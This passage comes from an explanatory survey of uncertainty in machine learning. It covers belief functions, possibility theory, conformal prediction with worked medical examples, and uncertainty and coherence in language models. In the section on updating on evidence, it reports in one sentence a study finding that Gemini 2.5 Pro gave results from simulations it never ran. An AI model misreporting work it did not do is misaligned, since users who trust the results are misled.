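These networks do not use Dempster's rule, even to combine information from several sources. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. Each paper receives information from its neighbours, and combining it is close to the problem that Shenoy and Shafer solved for belief functions in the 1980s. But here ordinary network layers combine the information, and a belief function appears only at the end. By default, this version still keeps every set of classes.

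These networks keep only three parts of belief function theory: mass on sets of answers, belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits, and the conversion to one distribution. They omit the combination of evidence, but a developer could restore it by applying Dempster's rule to the outputs of two such networks, for instance from two hospitals, provided that the networks shared neither pretrained weights nor patient records.

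## Possibility theory and prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Researchers have built several kinds of neural network around belief functions and credal sets, but possibility theory remains largely unexplored in deep learning, according to *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026). Possibility theory grew out of fuzzy sets, which let people calculate with words such as "young". A person of 35 might belong to the set of young people to degree 0.6. If all we know about Anna is that she is young, the possibility that she is 35 is then 0.6.

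### Fuzzy rules without an expert

Someone who writes the rule "if the temperature is high, open the valve" can draw a curve for "high" and explain it, but a program that learns from data has no author who can do this. Hüllermeier (2015), in *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, gave this as one reason why machine learning had flourished with almost no help from fuzzy methods.

Most fuzzy research on learning took a standard method, such as a decision tree, and replaced its sharp categories with fuzzy ones. The new classifier still turned ordinary inputs into ordinary labels, and a more flexible conventional model could often bring the same improvement. A few fuzzy rules written by an expert were easy to understand, as supporters claimed, but an accurate model learned from data may need hundreds. The learned categories also may not match any word. For example, the ages in a population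 do not form three clusters called "young", "middle-aged" and "old". Even when a category has a name, "petal length between 3.5 and 5.1" is clearer than "petal length is medium" to readers who are not botanists.

Drawing on experience as a reviewer and editor rather than on a survey, Hüllermeier partly blamed the isolation of fuzzy research. Fuzzy papers appeared almost entirely in the field's own journals and conferences, and most still dealt with rule learning, which other researchers had largely abandoned in the 1990s. A harder problem was that many papers never explained what a degree of membership meant, so it was unclear how to check a fuzzy prediction against data. Hüllermeier still thought that possibility theory and its relatives could help a great deal in handling uncertainty, because ignorance is not the same as chance. Statisticians were already developing a way to check possibilities,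 and Hüllermeier later co-wrote a paper on its connection with machine learning.

### Degrees that data can contradict

Their approach judges a method by how it treats the truth over many uses. A possibility contour is the function that gives each candidate value its possibility, and its highest value is 1. A method for producing contours is valid if, for every α between 0 and 1,

the probability that the true value gets a possibility of α or less is at most α.

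Suppose a program assigns possibilities to the diagnoses of 1,000 patients. If its method is valid, the true diagnosis should have a possibility of 0.1 or less in no more than about 100 cases. Read this way, the 0.2 for allergy in the earlier medical example could be tested against hospital records. However, a program that gives every diagnosis a possibility of 1 is valid but useless, and the validity requirement lacks the penalty that a proper scoring rule would impose.

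Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, describe a general way to build valid contours. An inferential model, in the version they use, starts from observed data x and an unknown quantity θ:

1. It calculates the relative likelihood R(x, θ), which is the probability of the data under θ divided by the highest probability that any value gives them.
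2. It sets the contour π(θ) to the probability, if θ is true, of getting data whose relative likelihood at θ is R(x, θ) or lower.
3. It gives any claim the highest π(θ) among the values of θ that make the claim true.

Suppose eight of ten patients with a certain cough have flu. The best-fitting flu rate is 0.8, and a rate of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.5^10 / (0.8^8 × 0.2^2), or about 0.146. If the rate really were 0.5, the results that fit it this badly or worse would be 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 patients with flu. Their total probability is 112/1,024, so the possibility of that rate, π(0.5), is about 0.109. The claim "the rate is at most 0.5" also gets 0.109, because that is the highest value of π among the rates it covers. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would instead integrate the posterior over those rates, which gives 0.033. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025) write in *Valid and efficient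 possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* that "optimization is to possibility theory what integration is to probability theory".

The second step makes the contour valid. The relative likelihood is already a possibility contour, because its highest value is also 1, but it can give the true parameter values far too low a possibility. With ten unknown parameters and plenty of data, the usual large-sample approximation implies that the true combination has a relative likelihood of 0.05 or less about 82% of the time.

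A single probability distribution cannot be reliable in this sense for every claim. Any smooth posterior for the flu rate assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that the rate is not within a tiny distance of its true value, and that claim is false. Statisticians call this problem false confidence. Martin and colleagues give a less artificial example, about where a straight line fitted to data crosses zero. The true crossing was at −3, but in about 90% of 1,000 simulated data sets of 25 observations each, a standard Bayesian analysis gave a probability over 0.6 to the false claim that the crossing was above −1. The line's slope was small compared with the noise, so the crossing was hard to estimate from the data. A Bayesian who knew something about the slope could do better, but someone using the default prior would see no sign that such knowledge was missing.

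Inferential models require a correct statistical model, and their second step needs a separate calculation, often a simulation, for each value of θ. Such calculations are unrealistic when θ represents the millions of weights in a neural network. Conformal prediction, which Martin and colleagues describe as a special case of their framework, treats the network as a black box and avoids both requirements.

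### Conformal prediction with nine patients

Suppose a trained network makes predictions for nine patients with known diagnoses who were not in its training data. For each patient, the program calculates a score that is high when the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true diagnosis. The nine calibration scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.

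When a tenth patient arrives, the program tries each diagnosis in turn. With n calibration scores, it calculates

value of a label = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's score) / (n + 1).

| | Network's probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.72 | 0.28 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Cold | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Allergy | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.1 |

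The prediction set contains every label whose value is above α. With α = 0.1 it contains flu and cold, and with α = 0.2 it contains only flu.

The guarantee requires the ten patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If no two scores are equal, the score of the tenth patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. One time in ten it is the highest, which gives a value of 0.1. Ties can only raise the value, so the set with α = 0.1 misses the true diagnosis at most 10% of the time, however poor the network is, though a poor network generally produces larger sets.

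Nine calibration patients are too few for a useful 95% guarantee. With nine, no value can fall below 0.1, so at α = 0.05 the set always contains every diagnosis. The program needs at least 19 calibration patients before it can exclude a diagnosis.

### When the values form a possibility contour

*Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems* (Cella and Martin, 2021) showed that conformal values can serve directly as a possibility contour if the highest value is 1. This condition usually holds when the program predicts a number and the score is the distance from the prediction, because the predicted number itself has distance 0 and so gets a value of 1. It can fail when the program predicts labels. In the table, the highest value is 0.6, so the prediction set would be empty at α = 0.6.

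There are two standard repairs:

| | Original value | Divide by the highest | Raise only the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cold | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Allergy | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

Dividing by the highest value has the same effect as rescaling in Dempster's rule, with the missing 0.4 as the conflict. Raising only the highest value leaves the other diagnoses less plausible than dividing does, so the prediction sets can be smaller. With α = 0.2, the set based on the divided values would still include a cold. Both repairs preserve the coverage guarantee because neither lowers any value. According to *Validity, consonant plausibility measures, and conformal prediction* (2020), turning conformal values into a contour creates no new computational difficulties.

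The last column gives flu a necessity of 0.8 and "flu or cold" a necessity of 0.9. These bounds define a credal set. "Flu or cold" is the smallest set of diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.9 under every distribution in that credal set, and it is also the prediction set for α = 0.1. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) proved in *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* that these two sets agree in general. A developer can therefore get a credal set with a statistical guarantee from any classifier, without the special training that credal networks need.

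The contour also assigns degrees to other claims, such as "flu or allergy". Cella and Martin argue that no single predictive distribution can make such degrees reliable for every claim, and *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. Under Cella and Martin's guarantee, the program gives a false claim a necessity of 0.8 or more for at most 20% of patients. That limit applies to all patients together, so if only a quarter of them receive a necessity that high for flu, most of that quarter could still not have flu.

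### What the guarantee does not cover

Coverage is an average over cases. If 90% of patients are adults and their sets contain the truth 95% of the time, the sets for children can contain it only 45% of the time and overall coverage will still be 90%. Cella and Martin note that the guarantee implies nothing about coverage for patients with particular features. A hospital can calibrate adults and children separately, but then it needs enough calibration patients in each group.

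The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With nine calibration patients and α = 0.1, about 13% of samples would produce sets that contain the truth for fewer than 80% of later patients. With 999, coverage would nearly always be within about two percentage points of 90%.

Shifted data are a more serious problem, because they break exchangeability. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and on its images the true diagnosis scores above 0.85, the highest calibration score, for 40% of patients. The sets that were meant to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time now contain it only 60% of the time. The program will not detect this until someone checks the new diagnoses, and its sets may look as precise as before. For example, if the network wrongly gives an unfamiliar patient a flu probability of 0.99, the set will contain only flu.

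A prediction set can be large because of chance alone. Someone who knows that a die is fair still needs all six sides for a 90% prediction set, because five sides cover only 83%. The contour does not separate chance from ignorance either. If a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 for every toss, heads and tails both get a conformal value of 1, whether the coin is unfamiliar or has a million recorded tosses. An inferential model for the coin's rate of heads does distinguish these two cases, because its contour narrows as tosses accumulate.

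Even an empty set can be misleading. Suppose the network gives each of the three diagnoses a probability of one third. Each diagnosis then has a score of 0.67 and therefore a value of 0.2, so with α = 0.2 the program returns no diagnosis. After either repair all three values are 1, which represents complete ignorance in possibility theory, even though the network's uncertainty may be entirely aleatoric.

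### Learning with possibility functions

Some recent methods use possibilities during learning. They rely on a version of Bayes' rule with a maximum in the denominator:

f(θ|y) = p(y|θ) × f(θ) / the maximum of p(y|θ′) × f(θ′) over all θ′.

If every diagnosis starts with a possibility of 1 and a test result is seven times as probable with flu or a cold as with an allergy, the possibilities become 1 for flu, 1 for a cold and 0.14 for an allergy. Splitting "cold" into two diagnoses doesn't change these values, as with belief and plausibility. In *What should we update?*, Houssineau (2026) counts this stability as an advantage, but lists the inability to draw random samples from a possibility function as a drawback. Sampling methods for Bayesian networks therefore cannot be applied directly to possibility functions.

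*Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Thomas and Houssineau, 2024) applied the approach to active learning. Under one of its rules, the program requests the label of the example whose current classification has the lowest necessity. Suppose the probability of a positive label is between 0.6 and 1 for one example and between 0.45 and 0.55 for another. The first probability is more uncertain, but only the second could be on either side of 0.5, so only the second example could change class. Over eight yes-or-no data sets, this rule had an average rank of 1.37 for final accuracy, compared with 2.12 for the standard method and 5.12 for random choice. A second rule, based on the gap between upper and lower probabilities, ranked 2.00. The differences in accuracy were often small, for example 88.6% against 87.3% on one data set and 95.0% for both on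 another.

The comparison left out methods that estimate how a new label would improve predictions everywhere. It also does not show that the better rule needs possibility theory. For yes-or-no questions, the sign of a hidden quantity decides the class. If μ is the estimated value of that quantity and σ is its uncertainty, the necessity is 1 − exp(−μ²/2σ²), which depends only on |μ|/σ. The Bayesian probability that the estimate has the wrong sign also depends only on |μ|/σ, so choosing examples by that probability would select exactly the same ones.

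The regression paper by Martin and colleagues is about choosing which variables to include in a model. The likelihood alone always favours including them all, so the analyst adds a prior contour such as e^(−γk) for a model with k variables and leaves the rest of the prior unspecified. With γ = 1, the prior possibility is 1 for no variables, 0.37 for one and 0.14 for two. In 10,000 simulated data sets with three candidate variables, the resulting confidence sets contained the true model about as often as promised, or more often, except for a slight shortfall at some levels that the researchers attributed to their computational shortcut. Coverage could be well below the promised level in a Bayesian analysis with the same prior on the number of variables and default priors on the rest.

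The method considered all 256 possible models based on combinations of eight clinical measures from the records of 97 men with prostate cancer. With γ = 2, the 95% set contained nine models, all of which included the tumour's volume and whether it had spread to the seminal vesicles. With γ = 1.5, the set grew to 43 models. The guarantee assumes that the prior contour is right, so the result depends on someone's judgement of how simple the truth is likely to be. Like an older theory, the method still needs expert opinion, but the expert supplies one number instead of a full set of priors.

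Ni and colleagues introduced possibilities into deep learning with a method called DAPPr. In principle, each setting of a network's weights has a possibility equal to its relative likelihood, and a prediction gets the highest possibility of any weights that produce it. To avoid searching through all the weights, Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training example without affecting the others. For a patient labelled "flu", a prediction that gives flu a probability of 0.7 then has a possibility of 0.7. A second network learns to output a function that assigns possibilities to predictions in this way, in one pass, from the same parameters that evidential deep learning uses.

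The table compares DAPPr with F-EDL, a recent evidential method, and with the random-set network. The detection scores are out of 100.

| | DAPPr | F-EDL | Random-set | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 92.0% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10: detecting house numbers | 91.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100: accuracy | 70.9% | 69.4% | 68.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100: detecting other photographs | 79.1 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
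| 200 bird species: accuracy | 56.0% | 42.5% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

DAPPr also worked well when the team trained Mistral-7B, a language model, on multiple-choice science questions. It scored 90.2 at detecting questions from a commonsense test, compared with 63.7 for ordinary training.

Much of the improvement seems to come from an extra penalty on evidence for wrong classes. On the bird photographs, removing the penalty lowered DAPPr's accuracy from 56.0% to 49.6% and its average detection score from 72.2 to 53.7, below an ordinary network's 62.4. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty by the principle that possibilities should not go beyond the evidence, but the penalty does not follow from their version of Bayes' rule.

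The simplification also removes the size of the training set from the target, as in evidential deep learning. Even so, in an experiment on CIFAR-100, DAPPr's reported ignorance fell steadily as the training set grew, while the evidential network's sometimes rose. This is encouraging, although some of the fall may reflect better recognition of the images. DAPPr also leaves out the step that makes an inferential model valid, so it gives no guarantee about how often the true answer receives a low possibility. A developer who needs a guarantee can use DAPPr's outputs as conformal scores and calibrate them on fresh examples.

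## Language models, whose uncertainty is about text

A multiple-choice question gives a language model a short list of possible answers, like the list of diagnoses in a medical program. Most requests come without such a list. The model writes free text one token at a time, and its only fixed list of options is its vocabulary. It assigns probabilities to the next token, but the user usually wants to know how likely a claim is to be true.

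### One claim, many wordings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia many times, and the model answers as follows:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.3 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.3 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.3 |
| "Sydney" | 0.1 |

No single wording of the answer has a probability above 0.3, although the model names Canberra 90% of the time. The first token's probability is even less informative, because an answer that starts with "It" or "The" could go on to name any city.

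The entropy of these four probabilities is 1.31, close to the maximum of 1.39. If a question about a smaller country produces four different cities with the same probabilities, the entropy is again 1.31. Entropy therefore cannot distinguish a model that varies its phrasing from one that is guessing.

Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings solves the problem in this example, but nobody can list in advance every wording of a claim, or every claim a model might make. Even the total of 0.9 measures what the model tends to write. A developer could raise it without giving the model any new evidence about Australia, by lowering the temperature setting so that the model favours its most probable tokens more strongly.

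### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure called semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording:

1. The program samples several answers to the same question.
2. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. It usually does this by checking whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. The program adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals:

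SE = −(the sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over all groups c).

For the capital of Australia, the groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. For the smaller country it stays at 1.31. (The paper's formula for estimating semantic entropy from samples averages −ln p(c) over the groups. Counting each group once gives 1.20 for Australia, so the average should run over the sampled answers.) Sampling many answers takes time, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a faster method, which trains a small additional model to predict semantic entropy from the language model's internal activity.

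The grouping step is easy to get wrong. If the second model fails to match the full sentence about Canberra with the two short answers, the groups become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy rises to 0.90. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual ways of comparing answers on 1,000 pairs of each kind:

| Method of comparison | Example or type of pair | Same meaning? | Average similarity |
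|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
| The language model's internal state | "Paris is the capital." / "Madrid is the capital." | No | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | "It is Paris." / "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | "The capital of France is Paris." / "Paris" | Yes | 0.27 |

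They then trained an encoder for this purpose, which learned to place correct answers to a question close together and incorrect ones further away. They tested it with six small models, each on three sets of questions. With the new encoder, the chance that semantic entropy ranks a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one rose from 61% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Across seven measures of uncertainty, the encoder improved 120 of 126 results, so better comparison helps. But no method of comparing answers can detect an error that the model repeats every time, because the semantic entropy is then 0.

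### When training on tokens gives calibrated answers

Grouping also allows researchers to test calibration on open-ended questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers to each question and used another model to reduce each answer to a short standard form. They then compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was right. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them to be. This held for models with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters.

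Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration by the training loss, which is the logarithmic score for each token. If a model gave one meaning a probability of 70% but was right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by making every wording of that answer less likely. To do so, it has to predict which answer it will give before it writes the first word. They fully prove only one of the three steps in this argument, but its predictions fit their experiments. Models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, since a model may not be able to predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. They were also poorly calibrated after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which does not use the logarithmic score.

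Uncertainty over tokens can therefore give well-calibrated uncertainty over answers, if someone adds up the probabilities of the different wordings of each answer. Most of today's assistants don't meet the other conditions, because their developers have tuned them to follow instructions and they often reason before they answer.

### Belief in sets of tokens

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) applies the random-set network to text. Its example is the unfinished sentence "Joe likes to play", which an ordinary model might continue with "baseball" or "basketball", with probability 0.5 each. A belief function could put a mass of 1 on the pair if the model does not know which sport Joe likes, or 0.5 on each word if Joe likes both equally. The pignistic probabilities are the same in both cases.

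A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2^32,000 subsets, too many to give each one a belief, so a clustering program selects 8,000 groups of tokens that a trained model represents in similar ways. The network outputs 40,000 beliefs, one for each token and one for each group. Training works as it does for images, and the language model uses the pignistic probabilities to pick each next token.

As with images, the weakness is that training does not encourage the network to leave mass on larger sets. If half of the training sentences continue with "baseball" and half with "basketball", a well-trained network should learn the belief function that is supposed to mean "Joe likes both", even if it has no information about Joe.

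In the experiments, the change improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2, from 91.6% to 93.0% for Mistral and from 87.6% to 91.8% for Phi-2. The evidence about uncertainty is weaker. For Llama 2, the only model in this part of the study, the entropy of the predictions hardly differed between right and wrong answers to these questions. When the team paired stories with unrelated questions, the average width of the credal set rose from 0.13 to 0.28, while the ordinary model's entropy rose from 0.39 to 0.90. These increases are about 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations, so the width of the credal set was hardly better than entropy at detecting the mismatch. In a similar test with multiple-choice questions, it was slightly worse, at 0.3 standard deviations against 0.4.

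A set of tokens is also not a set of claims. "Canberra" and "The" can begin the same answer, but a program that groups similar tokens would hardly put them together. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compared decisions about tokens with decisions about meanings. They fine-tuned five slightly different versions of a model and recorded the lowest and highest probability that each answer received. The program commits to an answer only if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every rival, which is the interval dominance rule from the betting game. Two versions are enough to show the difference:

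| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| "Sydney" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The program cannot commit to either wording, but both versions give the meaning "Canberra" a probability of 0.9. Similarly, on trivia questions that came with a relevant passage, the program almost never committed to a first token, because one version wrote its answers in lower case and the others used capitals. But it often committed to a meaning, and was usually right.

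On questions about stories, the program committed to a meaning in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, and over 90% of these answers were right. When the researchers swapped in a different story, the program committed in only 4% to 8%. Much of the benefit comes from having five versions. On the 80% of story questions where Gemma 2 was most certain, it got 85.0% right when certainty was ranked by the credal measure and 84.5% when it was ranked by the entropy of the five versions' average.

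### Do stated probabilities fit together?

A user can also ask the model for a probability. That number refers to a claim, but it may not be consistent with the model's other probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the deviation from 1 was 0.293 with probabilities taken from the first token of the answer and 0.122 with probabilities that the model stated in words. It was 0.064 for Jev, a model that outputs decisions together with probabilities. Jev still tended to give single statements too high a probability. When exactly one of three statements had to be true, its probabilities for them added up to about 1.14.

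Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a harder test that involves a hidden fact. In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. From the numbers in the question, the probability that this source is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

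0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations and compared each direct answer with the one implied by the model's other answers. The gap between the two is in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The persistent part estimates how much of the gap remains after allowing for changes caused by rewording the question. It comes from a smaller set of questions and gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap.

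| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The best two models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording, so averaging several of them would help. Gemini's inconsistencies tend to remain however the question is worded. Models that reasoned more were not more coherent, and neither was a single model when it reasoned longer about the same question. On simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, the models typically deviated by 0.02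 or less.

A large gap is a useful warning because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's error was two to five times as large as when the gap was below 0.1. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A large gap does not show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. A small gap does not guarantee accuracy either, as GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers still had an average error of 0.34.

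Coherence also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about future events in 30 scenarios and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, if exactly one of two outcomes will happen, someone who gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets that will return exactly 1. In separate conversations, more than half of the answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of test. Within one conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4. Potash's models did much better in separate conversations, probably because most of them are newer and they could work out their answers from the records in the question.

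Perfect coherence is too strict a standard. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.21% of the test items met all four coherence conditions exactly. But making the probabilities coherent typically required changing them by only 1.5 percentage points for questions about the locations of cities and about six for the meanings of words, differences that would seldom change a medical decision.

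### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models follow Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models all the relevant probabilities. A model then chose experiments, received the results and gave a new probability for each class. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models gave the true class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. Gemma 4 matched the ideal Bayesian when it used step-by-step reasoning.

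In a harder version, the posterior has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a real simulation and again matched the ideal. The researchers supplied every prior and likelihood, so these results show that models can do the calculation, but not whether they can judge what the probabilities should be.

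Models can also learn to update their beliefs without writing out the calculation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights and learns a customer's preferences over five rounds. One copy of Gemma 2 had learned from an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and another from the customers' true choices. The first copy agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%.

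That comparison favours the first copy, which was trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant, so its errors are better evidence. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. The researchers also read estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both networks, and the first copy's were closer to the Bayesian posterior. When they transferred these estimates into the second copy, its recommendations improved, though not to the first copy's level. The first copy had therefore learned something about weighing evidence in this task, but the study does not show that the skill carries over to other subjects.

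### When the request is unclear

In a conversation, part of the uncertainty may be about what the user wants. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that this makes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a poor fit for agents. They first point out that definitions of the terms conflict. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin lands either always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining hypotheses. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were almost perfectly correlated, so in practice the estimates measured much the same thing.

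Kirchhof and colleagues' main example is the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has different answers in different countries. Suppose a model gives one date a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Those probabilities could reflect uncertainty only about which country the user means, or only about the date in a known country. In the first case the model should ask the user, and in the second it should look the date up. Classifying the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic does not settle which to do. Uncertainty about the user's meaning is aleatoric because the words alone cannot resolve it, but also epistemic because one question could. The researchers want agents to detect missing information, ask about it, and explain any remaining doubt in words that name the alternatives.

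They accept that the two terms are still useful during training, for instance when a developer chooses which examples to label. They also accept that an agent might learn from past conversations when to ask a question, at least in routine customer service, and that a number is easier to use than an explanation when another program has to act on it.

Another reply, drawn from the older theories, is to treat the user's meaning as one more variable. Assigning a probability to each combination of country and date distinguishes the two cases, and the calculation from the refund example then shows whether asking is worthwhile. MYCIN also asked the physician for missing facts, but its builders had written the questions in advance, while an agent must work out for itself that the country matters. The criticism therefore applies to the two labels and to fixed lists of variables more than to probability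 itself. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) follows Kirchhof and colleagues in treating incomplete requests as a separate category. It also warns that agents tend to be overconfident, and an overconfident agent will ask too rarely.

### Letting a solver do the calculation

A language model can also build the kind of structure the older theories need. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model reads a description of a situation and names the hidden factors, the observations and the quantity to estimate. The model then writes a probabilistic program, which states how the variables depend on one another, and a solver calculates the posterior. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) lists projects that do this in several programming languages, including ProbLog, the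 language that DeepProbLog extends. This restores the expert system's division between a knowledge base and an inference engine, with a language model in place of the expert.

The solver removes calculation errors, as the protein experiment showed, but it uses whatever numbers it is given. Potash's results suggest that getting those numbers right is the harder part. When the questions stated every probability, the models' direct answers had an average error of 0.09 in log-odds. When the questions used words such as "usually", the error was 0.69, so the odds were typically wrong by a factor of two. Some of that error comes from the vagueness of the words, but the error is still larger than those that made little difference to diagnoses in Oniśko and Druzdzel's networks.

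The solver will also run a program that has the wrong form. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) gives the example of two common distributions for counts, the Poisson and the negative binomial, which differ by one word in the code. Suppose a clinic averages four emergencies a day. Under a Poisson distribution, the variance is also 4, and ten or more emergencies occur on about 0.8% of days, or three days a year. If the true variance is 12, a negative binomial gives 7.5%, or about 27 days a year. The paper proposes comparing the program's predictions with data and returning any mismatch to the language model for correction. This can work for a clinic with good records, but a forecast about a unique event has no such data.

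Overlapping evidence is another source of error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests a forecasting agent that applies Bayes' rule to likelihoods estimated by a language model. Suppose two news reports each favour an event by 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the agent multiplies the two ratios to get 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If both reports repeat the same press release, the right answer is 4 to 1, or 0.8. The agent can reduce this kind of error by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, and a power of one half would give exactly 0.8 here. But the right power depends on how much the reports overlap, and the agent lacks that information. The researchers chose the power using the same questions they tested the agent on, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

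The most serious error is a missing cause. If a language model leaves earthquakes out of the burglar-alarm program, an alarm proves a burglary, and the solver returns a probability of 1 instead of 0.36. But unlike a network's weights, the program is short enough for a person to read, and someone who knows about alarms may notice the omission.
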